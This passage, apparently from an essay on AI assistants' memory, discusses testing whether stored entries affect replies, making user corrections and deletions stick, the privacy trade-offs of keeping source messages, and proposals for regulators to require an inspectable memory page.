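Suppose steakhouses appear in 2 of 20 replies with the entry and 14 of 20 without it. Then $\Delta$ is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.12, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The woman would learn that the entry affects the replies, but not how the model used it.

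The test can miss a cause if two entries have the same effect. If the store also contains "avoids meat", hiding either entry alone might change nothing, and she could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Generating 40 replies also takes too much computation to do for every question, so an assistant would have to offer the test only on request.

### Making a correction count

Software can add "eats meat again" to a text store much as Personis added a correction to a component. Deleting an entry is different from adding a correction. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) cites a distinction from belief revision theory between removing a belief and asserting its opposite. The woman who lost her job wants the belief removed, because its opposite would be false.

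In Personis, a resolver could guarantee that a user's correction outranked older guesses. A language model given both "vegetarian" and "eats meat again" might follow either. It would be safer for the assistant's software to first apply a rule such as "the user's latest statement wins" to the stored sentences, and give the model only the result.

The rule carries over unchanged, but without components the software first has to decide which sentences are about the same thing. PACMI uses a language model to judge whether new evidence updates or contradicts each memory, then applies fixed rules to that judgement. The model can still make a mistake, but the software can record the model's judgement so that a person can inspect it. No one can do that if the model settles the conflict while writing a reply.

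### The price of keeping evidence

To explain an entry such as "short of money", the software has to keep the messages it came from, which are personal data that the woman may later regret sending. If an assistant already stores every chat, linking entries to messages adds little to what it holds, but a service that would otherwise delete chats after a month would have to keep far more. It could instead delete the message and keep only a note such as "she said this on 9 March". The note would still distinguish what she said from what the software inferred, but she could no longer check whether the software had misread her.

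Preventing a deleted fact from returning also seems to require a record of it. Saleh and colleagues tested software that instead stores a coded fingerprint of the exact text and rejects any new memory that matches it. Nobody can read the deleted fact from the fingerprint without the key. But the match has to be exact, so a fingerprint of "has lost her job" would not block "is unemployed".

A readable profile is also easy for anyone else who uses the device to read. The woman's partner could already learn about the lost job by searching her old chats, but with the summary he would only have to read one sentence. Requiring a password to open the memory page would remove much of this risk with few drawbacks.

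Shared accounts are harder to deal with because the software attributes everyone's messages to one person. Some complaints in the Reflective Layer study were about inferences drawn from what another user of a shared account had typed. A link to the source helps because people can often tell that they didn't ask a question, but it also shows them what the other person asked.

Most people won't read a long list of memories, even if the software has linked it well to evidence. Vaithilingam and colleagues chose lists of 30 items because checking by hand was already becoming unwieldy at that length. They found that a precise search for everything that conflicted with one new fact could easily take ten minutes. Kay's solution for large user models, an overview with details on demand, still makes sense here. Software can also save people effort by flagging only likely conflicts, though in early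 trials of Semantic Commit the highlights sometimes led people to ignore all the other items.

Xu and colleagues object that item-by-item controls require people to discover what an assistant has remembered before they can do anything about it. Their standing rules avoid this for whole categories of information. But Monteiro and colleagues point out that a lasting preference saves effort but loses context. For example, a rule against remembering anything about money might also block the cheap recipes the woman still wants. Standing rules probably work best for a few sensitive subjects, with links to evidence for everything else.

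### Should regulators require a memory page?

Feng and colleagues examined 22 AI agents and proposed six interface features that regulators could require. One is memory that people can inspect and edit, including characteristics the agent has inferred about them. Because a company could comply but still hide the page deep in a settings menu, they also suggest requiring "a minimum number of clicks", presumably meaning as few as possible.

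Companies already have good reasons to offer such features, but the paper argues that without regulation they might remove them for convenience, under market pressure or after A/B tests. In 2026, OpenAI replaced a list of memories with a summary that may omit details. This is a reasonable example of the risk, although some users can still open the list.

Part of the case against the proposal comes from the paper's own advice that regulators start with the features companies have the least incentive to provide. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all had memory pages by late 2026, so by that standard this requirement would not be urgent. But a company can attract customers with a memory page without making it complete or keeping links to the evidence, and few customers would notice.

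The requirement could also have unwanted effects, and Feng and colleagues recommend testing interface rules on users to catch such effects. A compulsory page might make people more confident without telling them much. Companies might also record fewer beliefs and rely more on searching old chats, which would leave the page accurate but nearly empty. A regulator would have to decide whether "memory" means a list of entries or everything from past conversations that can reach the model.

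Enforcement would be difficult too. An inspector can quickly confirm that a page exists, but needs access to the company's systems to check that it is complete. Feng and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators could check whether a required feature behaves as expected. Some checks could be simple. An evaluator could use a test account to tell the assistant an invented fact, delete it, and later try to get the assistant to reveal it, much as Saleh and colleagues did.

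A law could instead require results, for example that a deleted fact does not come back and that a correction changes the next relevant answer. Companies couldn't satisfy such a law with an empty page, and designers could replace the page if they found something better. But regulators would have to keep testing as the models changed, and a small developer might find it cheaper to remove memory.
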